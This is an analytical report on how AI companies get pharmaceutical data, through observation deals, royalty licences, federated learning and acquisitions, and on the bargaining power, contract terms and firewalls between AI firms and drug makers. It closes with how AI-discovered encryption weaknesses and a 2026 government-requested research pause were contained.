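These refusals come only from firms that spoke publicly. Anthropic did not answer Reuters' questions about its relationships with drug makers, so some of its partners may have granted training rights without announcing them. Firms that refuse also have more reason to say so than firms that agree, because a refusal reassures investors that the data are valuable.

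### What Generate got for letting Anthropic watch

Generate Biomedicines let Anthropic observe its work closely, instead of granting it a data licence, and in return received engineers and computing worth ten times its team's budget, according to The Information. Anthropic says its work with Generate and its other drug development partners has taught it how Claude needs to improve.

The arrangement makes sense for both sides. Anthropic can see where experienced scientists reject Claude's suggestions, which checks they run before trusting a result and how much time they lose between steps, little of which appears in a dataset. Generate gets help it could not have paid for itself and does not have to price its data. Engineering and computing time have market prices, so the two companies could avoid the valuation problem that Taylor-King describes.

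Generate also has less to lose from sharing data than a firm whose data are its main asset, because it already has an asthma drug in late-stage trials. Its experience may therefore be a poor guide for Relation or Noetik. The tenfold figure measures the computing power Anthropic supplied and may overstate the benefit to Generate, because a team that suddenly has ten times as much may not have enough good experiments to use it on.

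Observation can turn into training. Suppose a Generate scientist tells Claude that a design will fail because part of the protein tends to clump. Anthropic can learn from the conversation how the scientist works, but the expert correction in it would also make excellent training data. Anthropic could also turn the correction into a test question for future models without training on it directly.

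A careful agreement would specify who keeps such conversations, whether Anthropic may use them to test or train models, and whether the engineers who saw them may work on Anthropic's own drug programmes. It would also specify who must act if the engineers notice a possible danger to patients. Neither company has published the contract between them, so how it handles these points is unknown.

### Making the data or buying their owner

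An AI company that cannot license data can produce its own. Anthropic, for example, can do this in the biology laboratory described in Reuters' *Exclusive-Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026). With its own laboratory, a company can choose experiments for their value as training data, such as testing the designs for which the model's predictions are least certain. By contrast, a drug maker's archive contains only what its scientists needed to know at the time, often in formats that changed over the years.

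Scale is the main limit on reproducing proprietary data. In a European project called MELLODDY, which ran from 2019 to 2022, ten drug makers used more than 2.6 billion measurements of how molecules behave in laboratory tests. At a hypothetical $1 per measurement, reproducing them all would cost more than $2.6 billion. An AI company would not need them all and could use a good model to select a much smaller set. But some data cannot be produced quickly at any price. For example, a new study of how patients fare ten years after treatment has to follow them for ten years.

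Buying a company that owns data can be faster than agreeing on terms for sharing it. Luca Giani of the investment firm Alumni Ventures told Reuters that Anthropic and its rivals are looking for acquisitions in the drug industry and "are out to get more data." Anthropic's known purchases only weakly support this. Muppidi and Palazzolo reported for The Information that Coefficient Bio was founded only in the autumn of 2025, so it is unlikely to have had a large archive of experimental data when Anthropic bought it about six months later. It was building software to plan drug research and manage regulatory strategy, and its team joined the Anthropic group that makes tools for the industry.

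Mithril Medicine was developing treatments for two rare forms of muscular dystrophy, according to PYMNTS, so its data are probably valuable for those programmes but too narrow to improve a general model much. In both cases, Anthropic seems to have bought mainly people and projects.

A buyer also gets no more rights to the data than the seller had. If patients agreed to research on one disease, their consent does not cover training a general model, even if the data changes hands. When 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, more than two dozen American states sued to stop it from selling genetic data without customers' explicit consent. A non-profit led by its co-founder bought the business for $305 million, or about $20 for each of its roughly 15 million customers. That is less than it would cost to collect the samples again, but few owners of good data are bankrupt, and the buyer must still delete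 customers' data if they ask.

### Exclusive licences with royalties

A licence can meet some of Taylor-King's objections if it limits who may use the data and pays the owner more if the data prove valuable. For example, the AI company might receive exclusive rights to use the data for one disease for five years, in return for an upfront fee and a share of sales from any resulting drug. With a 2% royalty, the owner would receive $20 million a year from a drug with annual sales of $1 billion. Neither side would have to predict the value of the data.

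A royalty for the data owner works best when the AI company develops the drug itself or with a single partner, because the contract can name the project. It is much harder to apply to a model sold to thousands of customers, because the customers own their discoveries and the AI company usually receives no share of their drug sales to pass on. Even if it did, nobody could easily prove that one dataset had led the model to a particular molecule. The data owner would need to see records of how the AI company had used the data, and a company that trains on many secret datasets will be reluctant to show outsiders those records.

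Exclusivity also conflicts with the way AI companies make money. An exclusive licence stops other AI companies from using the data, but the licensee can still sell the improved model to the data owner's competitors. To protect the owner fully, the licensee would have to withhold that model from competing drug makers, and so lose them as customers for it.

One technical solution is to train an adapter, a small set of additional weights, on the data and leave the main model unchanged. The company can load the adapter only for the permitted project and delete it when the licence ends. An adapter may learn less than a model trained on the data from the start. The contract also has to cover the adapter's answers, because the company could otherwise train its next general model on them and transfer much of what the adapter learned.

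### Federated learning

In federated learning, the data stay with their owners and the model visits them. A coordinator sends each owner a copy of the same model. Each owner trains its copy on its own records and returns the changes to the weights, which the coordinator combines into an improved model. Then the next round begins. In the simplest version, the coordinator takes an average in which owners with more records count for more:

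**new weight = (n₁ × w₁ + n₂ × w₂ + n₃ × w₃) / (n₁ + n₂ + n₃)**

Here n is the number of records each owner has, and w is the value of one weight after training on them. Suppose three drug makers have 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 records. The weight starts at 0.50, and training on each company's data separately gives 0.60, 0.50 and 0.20. The new value is the average weighted by number of records, which is 0.53. The smallest company's data lowered the weight sharply in its own training but had little effect on the result, which is a drawback if that company was the only one studying a rare disease.

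MELLODDY used a more elaborate form of this method, in which ten drug makers trained a common core while each kept a private final layer for its own tests, so competitors could not see what it was testing for. The project reported that the combined models were about 4% better at classifying molecules as active or inactive, and that the range of molecules they could predict confidently grew by 10%. These gains are modest for so much data, but each company already had a large archive of its own. A company starting with little data would probably gain more.

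The AI Structural Biology consortium applies federated learning to protein structures. Its members include AbbVie, Johnson & Johnson, Bristol Myers Squibb, Takeda and Astex, and the German company Apheris supplies the software. The members are training OpenFold3, an openly available counterpart to AlphaFold, on their private structures of proteins attached to drug-like molecules. When *Nature* reported on the consortium in March 2025, the members planned to share the resulting model with one another but not with outsiders, including academics.

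Eli Lilly's TuneLab offers smaller biotechnology firms a similar exchange. They can use some of Lilly's internal models for free, and they help train them further through a federated system that keeps their data from Lilly. A firm that refuses to license its data to Anthropic might accept this because it knows it will get a model trained on results that Lilly spent years producing.

Data can leak even when they stay in place. In 2019, Zhu, Liu and Han showed that an attacker could reconstruct training images from the updates that a participant sends back. The coordinator can use encryption so that it sees only the combined update, and participants can add random noise to hide individual records, though too much noise makes the model worse. Participants also have to agree on formats and definitions. If one company calls a molecule toxic at a dose that another considers safe, the averaged model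 will learn from contradictory labels, and no one will be able to compare the two datasets to find the conflict.

Federated learning also leaves Taylor-King's objections about price and exclusivity largely unanswered. The owner's records stay on site, but every user of the finished model benefits from what it learned from them.

With frontier models, both sides have secrets to protect. Training Claude or GPT-6 on a drug maker's computers would put the model's weights, which are among the AI company's most valuable secrets, outside that company's control. Few drug makers have enough computing power to train such a model anyway. It would be more practical for drug makers to train a small specialist model together and let the frontier model query it, much as Claude already uses separate programs to predict protein structures. The AI company would pay for each prediction, and the drug makers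 could decide which queries to allow and which competitors may use the service.

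## Who gains bargaining power, and when do partners become competitors?

A drug maker that doesn't let an AI company train on its data can still become dependent on that company, because its scientists organise their work around the company's model. The AI company may also start developing drugs itself. Tony Wood, chief scientific officer of the British drug maker GSK, describes Anthropic as another competitor. But AI companies also need drug makers, as customers for their models and, if they find a promising molecule, as partners to run the trials and sell the medicine.

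### From supplier to competitor

Anthropic changed its position within a year. According to TipRanks' *Anthropic's Claude Enters Pharma Labs as AI Push Speeds Up Drug Work*, Anthropic said it wanted to help scientists when it launched its first life-science product in October 2025, whereas Isomorphic Labs was developing its own drugs. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Kauderer-Abrams said at the time that he wanted biologists everywhere to do a sizeable share of their work with Claude, as programmers already did. Eight months later he announced Anthropic's own drug programmes. Any customer that had relied on the earlier statement had no enforceable promise.

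An AI company's most basic source of bargaining power is its control of the model. The company sets the price, retires old versions and decides who may use the strongest ones. According to pharmaphorum's *The Claude effect*, Claude Science uses Anthropic's Opus models for biology instead of the more advanced Fable models, because Anthropic restricts what Fable will do in biology for safety reasons. Anthropic plans to give more approved users access. The restriction has a legitimate purpose, but it also lets Anthropic decide which drug makers get a better tool and when. If Anthropic's own researchers can use a stronger model first, they have a head start on its customers.

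The company may also learn what its customers are working on. Bristol Myers Squibb, for example, is using Claude to estimate the chance that an early-stage drug will succeed in trials, and a competitor would pay a lot for those estimates. Even if nobody at the AI company reads any conversations, usage figures could show a sudden rise in a customer's use of antibody-design tools, which suggests a new antibody programme.

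Finally, the company can enter the market. Kauderer-Abrams told pharmaphorum that within a handful of years one or a few skilled people, supported by AI agents, could run 10 or 20 drug programmes. If he is right, it will become much cheaper for an AI company to compete with its customers, though also cheaper for everyone else with access to a good model.

Specialist AI drug firms have felt this pressure most directly. Ren Feng, co-chief executive of Insilico Medicine, admitted that the technology giants' arrival had made his company anxious, according to the Chinese news magazine 中国新闻周刊's *英伟达、字节、谷歌，涌入“救命”的生意* (2026). Insilico also works with technology companies, using their general models to coordinate nearly 200 specialised models of its own. It has written more than 2,000 sets of life-science questions that its partners use to test their models, which helps possible competitors improve.

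Ren is no longer so worried. He thinks the technology giants need at least three to five years to check their models with experiments and bring molecules into clinical trials. Insilico also has drugs to sell, so it has less reason to worry than a firm that sells only prediction software. Most of its revenue of about $106 million in the first half of 2026 came from drug discovery and development, and in September the first patients received its lung disease drug, rentosertib, in a phase 3 trial.

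Edward Kliphuis of the investment firm Sofinnova predicts that a frontier AI company will buy a drug maker outright in 2027 (Ellis-Taitt, 2026, *AI Labs Are No Longer Just Selling Tools To Drug Developers*). The purchase would give the AI company trial staff, a sales force and decades of data at once. Anthropic could pay in shares without its founders losing control, because they keep 50.1% of the votes on most matters however many shares the company issues (Anthropic, 2026, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*).

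The greater cost would be lost customers. Nine of the ten largest drug makers have signed up to use Claude, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic sets out its biopharma ambitions in IPO doc* (2026), which describes the IPO prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026. If Anthropic bought one of the ten, the others would be buying a basic tool from a direct competitor. It could buy a small company working on rare diseases with much less trouble. Kliphuis's forecast is also only one investor's opinion, and biotechnology investors profit when more companies want to buy what they own.

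Anthropic's stated focus on diseases that drug makers find unprofitable reduces its conflict with them. EMARKETER's *Anthropic targets pharma with Claude Science platform and drug discovery ambitions* treats the company as a possible threat to drug makers but considers it far too early for sweeping conclusions. Anthropic could still compete with them, because methods developed for one disease can be used for others. For example, a better way to deliver a gene to muscle cells would help patients with a rare dystrophy but would also interest companies working on common muscle and heart diseases.

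Anthropic also has new shareholders to satisfy. CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease and generate big bucks* (2026) says the company must now show that it can keep growing and make a profit, and quotes a passage in the prospectus about AI's potential to cure diseases, including cancer. The passage shows that Anthropic's hopes extend well beyond neglected diseases to cancer, one of the most profitable areas of medicine. However, it describes what AI could do in general and does not announce a cancer programme.

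Drug makers do not necessarily avoid a partner that has its own drugs. Capsul News reports that Isomorphic raised $5 billion in November 2026 and signed a research deal with Merck two days later. Drug makers often compete with a company on one disease and work with it on another. They worry more about a supplier that learns about a project as a partner and then competes with it.

### What happened on Amazon and Android

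A similar conflict arises on online platforms, whose owners sometimes start selling the same products as the businesses that use them. In *Competing with Complementors* (2018), Feng Zhu and Qihong Liu followed more than 160,000 products that independent sellers offered on Amazon. Over ten months, Amazon began to sell about 3% of them itself. It tended to choose popular products with good reviews and to avoid those that required more work from the seller.

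Zhu and Liu also compared the products Amazon began selling itself with similar ones it did not. Shoppers paid less for shipping and demand rose, but the affected sellers became less likely to expand their business on Amazon. The study does not show that Amazon used confidential sales data to choose what to sell, because anyone can see which products have many good reviews.

The threat of entry alone can change how firms behave. *Threat of Platform-Owner Entry and Complementor Responses* (Wen Wen and Feng Zhu, 2019) compared Android apps in markets that Google seemed likely to enter with apps in other markets. As the threat grew, developers reduced their work on the affected apps by about 5% and raised prices by about 2%. They moved some effort to new apps and to apps that Google did not threaten. Many of the affected apps did much the same thing, so some of the lost work may have been wasteful.

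Entry can also encourage other developers. Jens Foerderer and colleagues found that developers of other photography apps released more major updates after Google launched its Photos app in 2015, probably because Google's app attracted attention to the whole category.

If AI companies follow Amazon's pattern, they will enter the parts of drug discovery that are already popular and need little extra work. Those parts are software for designing molecules and analysing data, so specialist AI firms are at more risk than large drug makers. AI companies will probably stay out of late-stage trials for longer, because trials require enormous effort. Anthropic's choice of neglected diseases doesn't fit this pattern, because Amazon chose products that were already selling well.

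The Android study suggests that customers will change their behaviour before an AI company competes with them. A drug maker that expects Anthropic to become a competitor might use Claude for documents and routine analysis but keep its best drug targets away from it. Anthropic would then lose business and see less of the hardest scientific work, even if it never started a drug programme.

The platform studies are a better guide to unpatented ideas and software than to finished drugs, because an AI company cannot sell another company's patented molecule the way Amazon can sell the same kettle as an independent seller. A drug maker can also switch AI suppliers more easily than a small seller can replace Amazon's customers.

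### The drug makers' alternatives

Large drug makers buy AI from many suppliers. *The 2026 Pharma R&D AI Sourcing Map*, Ilancheran's analysis for the purchasing research firm Beroe, counted 50 disclosed deals between January and mid-October 2026. Most of the 30 largest drug makers had made one or two, and seven had made at least three. About 64% of the deals concerned discovery and 12% were company-wide agreements, including those with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Companies do not disclose every deal, so the true numbers are higher.

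Wood can call Anthropic a competitor at little risk because GSK has other suppliers. According to Pharmaceutical Technology, GSK agreed in January 2026 to pay $50 million for a five-year collaboration with Noetik that included access to its virtual models of cancer cells, and on the same day bought access to patient data from the genomics company Helix. Noetik is one of the firms that refused to license data to Anthropic. In October GSK also signed up Chai Discovery, another AI company, after successful laboratory tests of its technology, according to dpa-AFX's *Chai Discovery Collaborates With GSK For AI Integration* (2026).

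Suppose an AI company's model adds $100 million to the value of a drug programme, and a rival's model would add $80 million. Under the bargaining formula from Grossman and Hart's theory, each side gets what it could earn without the other, plus half of the extra value from working together, so a better alternative increases what a side gets.

| Situation | Drug maker's fallback ($m) | AI company's fallback ($m) | Drug maker gets ($m) | AI company gets ($m) |
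|---|---|---|---|---|
| No other supplier | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| A rival supplier, with free switching | 80 | 0 | 90 | 10 |
| A rival supplier, but switching costs $30m | 50 | 0 | 75 | 25 |
| As above, and the AI company could earn $30m from a drug of its own | 50 | 30 | 60 | 40 |

The figures are invented, but they show why switching costs matter. Bristol Myers Squibb has given Claude to tens of thousands of employees, and Novo Nordisk has built a system for writing regulatory documents with Claude Code, according to 虎嗅网's *AI大厂进军医药，但资本市场等不了十年* (2026). Either company would have to retrain staff and recheck its procedures if it changed supplier. Switching may cost less for analysis. Claude Science saves the code and a description of the computing environment behind each result, so a customer could repeat the work with another company's model.

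The last row shows how an AI company can gain from being able to enter the market, even if it never does. But its threat to enter is only as credible as its ability to develop a drug, and drug makers control much of what it would need. It could hire a contractor to run the trials. *Anthropic's new pharma deal targets paperwork, not molecules* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ICON, one of the largest trial contractors, is giving Claude to 40,200 staff. However, trial contractors do not usually have a sales force, and the AI company would still need doctors and health systems to choose the drug after regulators approve it.

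### Leaks through contractors and former employees

A contractor that works for several clients may carry methods from one to another without copying any files. Suppose a laboratory spends three months learning to keep one client's protein from clumping. When the next client arrives with a similar protein, the technicians will start with the method that worked. Their experience is one reason to hire them, but it means the first client has paid to develop a method that also benefits the second.

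When an AI company sends its designs to an outside laboratory, the laboratory sees both the designs and the measurements, which a rival could use to train its own model. This risk was small for Anthropic's protein-binder tests because the company published the data, but it would be greater for a secret drug programme.

A client can divide the work so that no contractor sees all of it. Mithril Medicine used 11 laboratories, so each could have handled only a small part of the project, but Claude helped coordinate them all. When a client manages many contractors with one model, the model's supplier may be the only outside company that could piece together the whole programme. The client's agreement with that supplier is then more important than any of the laboratory contracts.

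Departing employees also take knowledge with them. Kevin Weil, formerly OpenAI's chief product officer, helped found Warp Sciences, which announced $215 million in funding in October 2026. According to 中国新闻周刊, the company makes and compares hundreds or thousands of variants of a client's molecule and does not develop its own drugs. There is no suggestion that Weil took anything confidential from OpenAI, but he has seen how an AI company plans its scientific work and can now use that experience to serve any drug maker.

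A company with an in-house laboratory does not share a contractor with its competitors, but its scientists can still leave to work for them. Anthropic's laboratory is in the San Francisco Bay Area, and California generally does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. A scientist there is not allowed to take secret files to a new employer but can take general skills, and it is often hard to distinguish secrets from skills.

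### Contract terms that shift the balance

**Exclusivity** stops one side from doing the same work with anyone else. Zhou Yiming, whose company does antibody research for drug makers, told 中国新闻周刊 that clients often forbid a contractor to work for anyone else on the same target for at least two years. Clients seldom make exclusive agreements with AI companies, because the technology could be out of date a year later and they could not use another supplier.

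To take an invented figure, if there is a 40% chance each year that a rival overtakes the best model, the leader has a 60% chance of staying ahead for one year but only an 8% chance of staying ahead for five. A drug maker can avoid being tied to a model that falls behind by asking for one-way exclusivity, in which the AI company agrees not to work on a particular target for others but the drug maker remains free to use other models.

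Contracts also have to settle **who owns improvements**. In a simple arrangement, the drug maker owns the molecule and the AI company owns any improvement to its model. Laboratory and analysis methods are harder to divide. For instance, Claude and BigHat's researchers changed how they scored BigHat's antibodies, and the new method could have been useful to other antibody companies. If the AI company may reuse such a method, the partner has helped its own competitors, but if the partner owns it outright, the AI company may be unable to apply a general lesson from the project.

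A **field-of-use limit** is a compromise that lets one side use an invention only for stated purposes, such as a single disease or type of drug. The partner could own the scoring method and let the AI company use it for anything except antibodies. Drug makers can also ask an AI company to stay out of a disease for several years. If nine of its customers each ask for this in five diseases, the company could be barred from working on 45 diseases, probably the most profitable ones. Neglected diseases may therefore be the easiest place for Anthropic to run its own programmes without upsetting anyone.

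An **internal firewall** separates the employees who help customers from those who work on the company's own drugs. It needs separate files, records of who opened them, and a waiting period before anyone moves from one team to the other. It should cover usage figures as well as conversations. It works less well at the top of the company, where the same executives decide what to sell and which diseases to study.

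Past experience with firewalls is mixed. In 2020 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon employees had used data about independent sellers to develop Amazon's own products, in violation of company policy. Two years later Amazon promised the European Commission that it would not use sellers' private data to compete with them. Intel, the chip maker, did better. Annabelle Gawer and Rebecca Henderson found in 2007 that Intel kept the group that helped outside companies build products for its chips apart from the groups that had to make a profit in the same markets. A separate team with different goals has less reason to misuse what it knows than a team restrained only by a rule.

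AI companies' standard terms also restrict **competing models**. Anthropic's 2025 business terms forbid customers from using its services to build a competing product or train a competing AI model. OpenAI's terms similarly forbid using its models' outputs to develop competing models, but exempt models that classify or organise data, provided the customer does not offer them to others. A drug maker could probably use OpenAI's outputs to train a private model that sorts molecules into toxic and safe ones, but not to create a general scientific assistant for sale.

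These terms are one-sided, since the AI company may develop a drug that competes with its customer's, but the customer may not build a model that competes with the AI company's. Anthropic's wording could also become ambiguous if the company starts licensing drug candidates, because a customer's drug might then count as a competing product. Anthropic probably did not intend that reading, and a large drug maker has enough bargaining power to have the contract rule it out, but a small biotechnology firm usually has to accept the standard terms.

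### Coefficient Bio and the Novartis board seat

Anthropic's prospectus lists the purchase of Coefficient Bio among its investments in better tools for the industry, according to pharmaphorum. On this account, the purchase should help customers, because a software company that understands drug development asks fewer basic questions and needs to observe less of their work. It may also know which projects customers would regard as a threat.

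But the same people could help Anthropic choose and run its own drug programmes. Coefficient's founders, Samuel Stanton and Nathan Frey, had worked in the computational drug discovery group at Genentech, part of the drug maker Roche. A drug maker's expertise can therefore reach an AI company through a start-up in less than a year, without any agreement between the two large companies. Other drug makers may worry more about losing their own scientists than about the tools Coefficient was building.

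The other link is Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, who sits on Anthropic's board. He can tell the other directors which plans would alienate drug makers, and his presence suggests that at least one large drug maker sees Anthropic as more than a rival. But Novartis competes with most of Anthropic's other large customers, who may fear that he will learn about their projects or get Novartis better terms.

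Narasimhan has duties to both Anthropic and Novartis. A director in this position usually leaves the room, and doesn't receive the papers, when the board discusses a deal with his other company or one of its competitors. Narasimhan would also have to do this if Anthropic considered a drug for a disease that Novartis treats, so the board would discuss the drug without its drug industry expert. Antitrust law can also prevent one person from helping to run two competing companies, which could become a problem if Anthropic's drug business grows.

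Anthropic's unusual structure helps only a little. According to the Anthropic filing, a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects most of its directors, who must weigh the public benefit as well as shareholders' profits. This may make it easier to spend money on neglected diseases, but it does not remove Narasimhan's conflict, which comes from his job at Novartis.

### Will the largest drug makers keep most of the value?

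In July 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* argued that the biggest winners from AI drug discovery may be large drug makers. The reasoning, according to 虎嗅网, is that models improve every few months and drug makers can combine several of them, but few companies have decades of private experimental data, their own laboratories and the ability to run trials around the world.

The way drug makers pay their partners seems to support this. AstraZeneca initially paid the Chinese drug maker CSPC $110 million, about 2% of the $5.33 billion their agreement could be worth. The rest depends on how the drugs progress. Ilancheran finds that most of the largest AI deals of 2026 also depend on milestones. These terms protect the buyer if the science fails, but a small first payment does not show who will gain most if it succeeds, because a partner whose drug reaches the market can still collect the later payments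 and sometimes a share of sales.

Ramy Farid, who runs the drug-software company Schrödinger, goes further and says that everyone has access to the same algorithms. He has an interest in this view, since his company sells simulations that produce data for AI models. His claim is also truer of specialised programs for predicting protein structures, many of which are free, than of frontier models, which only a few companies can build. If one of those companies moved well ahead of the others, drug makers would lose the alternative that gives them $90 million instead of $50 million in the invented example.

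Drug makers' advantage in data is also weaker than it looks. Liu Wei, the chief executive of the Chinese company BioMap, told 中国新闻周刊 that a single drug maker may have only 10 or 20 drug programmes, which produce a few dozen to a few thousand data points. He thinks a complex model of drug safety would need data from the whole industry. A large drug maker can keep its data from an AI company and still have too little to build such a model alone.

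Small biotechnology companies could also take part of the value. Niu Xinle, a Chinese healthcare investor, says most multinational drug makers have become less efficient at early research and now buy many of their drugs from others. If AI lets more small companies produce good candidates, drug makers will have more to choose from and can offer less for an ordinary one. But several drug makers will bid against one another for a drug that clearly works, so the seller will keep more of the gain.

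Investors are betting that AI companies will keep some of the gains from drug discovery. In October 2026 Isomorphic was negotiating to raise money at a valuation of at least $40 billion. Niu calculates that the company would have to be worth $400 billion for a new investor to make ten times their money, a value very few drug makers have reached in the past decade. He adds that many of these investors come from the technology industry and are used to new products quickly taking over whole markets, so the price may reflect those expectations more than Isomorphic's prospects.

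For now, the claim is most convincing for medicines that need large trials and a worldwide sales force, provided that several AI companies offer models of similar quality. It is much weaker for rare diseases, where trials are small and a few specialist hospitals may treat most of the patients. A company can bring a rare-disease drug to market without a large drug maker, so Anthropic has chosen the field where it least needs the large drug makers that are its biggest customers.

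The claim also gives AI companies a reason to compete with drug makers, and that reason grows with the share of the value drug makers keep. A company that charges for use of its model earns the same from a failed project as from one that produces a drug with sales of $1 billion a year. Ilancheran reports growing interest in charging for results, but says this is hard to do in discovery. Marta Zanchi, a health technology investor, told pharmaphorum that selling discovery software to drug makers "hasn't really worked very well" for start-ups, and that many start-ups now develop drugs jointly with drug makers. Insilico concluded that to make money from its technology, it had to develop drugs and license them.

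## Is dangerous knowledge easier to contain inside one company?

A leaked drug target costs a company money. Other results, such as a way to read encrypted messages or a change that makes a virus spread more easily, could harm people outside the project. A company that does such research has to limit who can learn the results, and every outside partner increases the number of people who can.

A **dangerous ability**, such as skill at finding flaws in encryption, belongs to the model itself. Anyone who can use the model can draw on that skill, but the company running it can refuse requests, record them and cut off a user. It loses this control if someone steals the model's weights, because a thief can run a copy without safeguards. A **dangerous finding** is a single result, such as one flaw. It may fit on a few pages, and nobody can make a reader forget it. **Dangerous materials**, such as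 live viruses, have to be moved physically, so locks, inventories and biosafety law work better on them than on information.

### Fewer sites, fewer leaks?

A company that works alone can restrict a result to the people who found it. It can log every request to the model and every file anyone opens, and it can stop a project the same day. With a partner, it needs an agreement for each of these steps. A university may have kept the right to publish, and a contractor may have its own copies of the records. Exploratory research can also turn up a danger that the contract didn't cover, and in Grossman and Hart's theory, whoever owns the results then decides what to do with them.

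The number of sites matters too. As an invented example, suppose each site has a 1% chance of a leak in any year, independent of the others. The chance of at least one leak among n sites is

**1 − (1 − 0.01)ⁿ**

This is 1% for one site and about 9.6% for ten. Over five years, the figures are 4.9% and 39.5%.

The calculation counts sites, but people are often the ones who leak. If 200 people know a secret and each has a 0.05% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of a leak that year is about 9.5%, whether they work in one building or ten. A company gains little from bringing a project in-house if it then lets its whole research staff read the results.

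The sum also assumes that every site is equally careful. Suppose a new in-house laboratory has a 3% chance each year of an accident with a dangerous organism, and an experienced outside laboratory has a 0.5% chance. The company could use six such laboratories at about the same total risk as its own. An AI company whose laboratory is less than a year old therefore has good reason to leave work with dangerous organisms to experienced laboratories.

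A single site can hide its own mistakes, because nobody outside sees its records. Suppose it has a 1% chance of a leak each year and would conceal or overlook half of its leaks. Ten partners might together have a 10% chance of a leak but, by checking on one another, miss only 5% of them. The yearly chance of an unreported leak is then about 0.5% in both arrangements. Unreported leaks can do the most damage, since nobody warns the people at risk.

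Finally, someone else may make the same discovery. In a 2017 study for the American research institute RAND, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart estimated that outsiders find about 5.7% of a stock of secret software flaws within a year. The table adds this rate and two higher ones to the invented example.

| Yearly chance that an outsider makes the same discovery | Chance that the knowledge gets out, one site | Chance that it gets out, ten sites |
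|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 9.6% |
| 5.7% | 6.6% | 14.7% |
| 30% | 30.7% | 36.7% |
| 70% | 70.3% | 72.9% |

If rediscovery is unlikely, keeping the work at one site removes most of the risk. At 70% a year, it makes hardly any difference.

Some mathematical secrets have lasted for years. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out the encryption method now known as RSA. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology independently discovered it and made it public in 1977. By 1974 IBM knew of a powerful way to attack ciphers, called differential cryptanalysis, and kept it secret after discussions with the US National Security Agency (NSA). Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the technique in 1990, and IBM researcher Don Coppersmith revealed in 1994 that the company had already known about it. The first secret lasted about four years and the second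 about 16, at a time when far fewer people outside governments studied cryptography and none of them had AI.

### The encryption weaknesses of 2026

Encryption relies on mathematical problems that take far too long to solve without a key. For most of these problems, nobody has proved that no shortcut exists, so cryptographers trust a system only after many people have tried and failed to break it. A frontier model can now try to break these systems, and the work requires no outside laboratory.

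Anthropic has published some of what it found this way. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme built to resist quantum computers, and a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use. In November the company published results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind much of the newer encryption.

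It handled its next findings differently. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. They did not name the algorithms, describe their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and were adding safeguards to stop both their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

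The companies did tell defenders that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the American post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now. Secrecy can give people time to replace the vulnerable encryption, but it cannot remove flaws that have always existed.

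When a company withholds a finding, a government can still check it, though other outsiders cannot. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, December 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the secret held for months while the companies and the Trump administration discussed it. This is some evidence that a few companies and agencies can contain a finding. The disclosure went less smoothly, with a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets before the joint statement, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). Researchers everywhere also learned from the announcement that there are weaknesses to find and which standards they can ignore.

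### The request to pause

According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the government that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics relevant to breaking encryption. They had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work, since the companies are responsible for their own security.

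VandeHei was unsure whether all the companies had complied. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report published by Geo News, cites two unnamed people who said that all three had. They said Google's cryptography research slowed almost to a stop in November, and one of them said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. The joint statement did not mention a pause.

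The same sources told Reuters that the NSA was considering going further by requiring security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, limiting commercial users' ability to find weaknesses, and getting the first look at any significant code-breaking result. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

Clearances would reduce the number of people who know a secret, but they would also exclude many of the people best able to judge it, because American AI companies employ experts from all over the world. One source said the government might even classify some foreign cryptographers' own work, barring them from reading it.

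The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, accepts secrecy about individual findings but opposes slowing the research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports responsible disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use, because defenders need time to assess and fix the problem. But she says nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within national borders or "a handful of AI laboratories". A country that slows its own research may learn of a weakness after its adversaries do. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has an interest in the demand for cryptography, but her argument does not depend on that interest.

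Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that foreign AI companies would continue the research and that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how companies do such sensitive work and who sees the results, because its interest in encryption is so strong.

Who is right depends on how likely rediscovery is. A pause avoids creating a secret that someone could steal if nobody else would find the weakness for ten years, but if others would find it within months, defenders mostly just lose their warning. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a short time, which supports Goldwasser. However, the companies have not said whether they found the same ones, and both have far more computing power than most possible rivals.

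### How long can a lead last?

A company can limit access to an ability only until someone releases a model that has it. Open-weight releases matter most because anyone can download and run the models, and their developers cannot log what users ask, refuse a request or withdraw the model.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. If a company's unreleased model is three months ahead of its public one, an open-weight model would match it in roughly six months, which is early June 2027 counting from early December 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing their own encryption in a period that includes that date, but organisations with older systems and fewer engineers would probably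 still be vulnerable.

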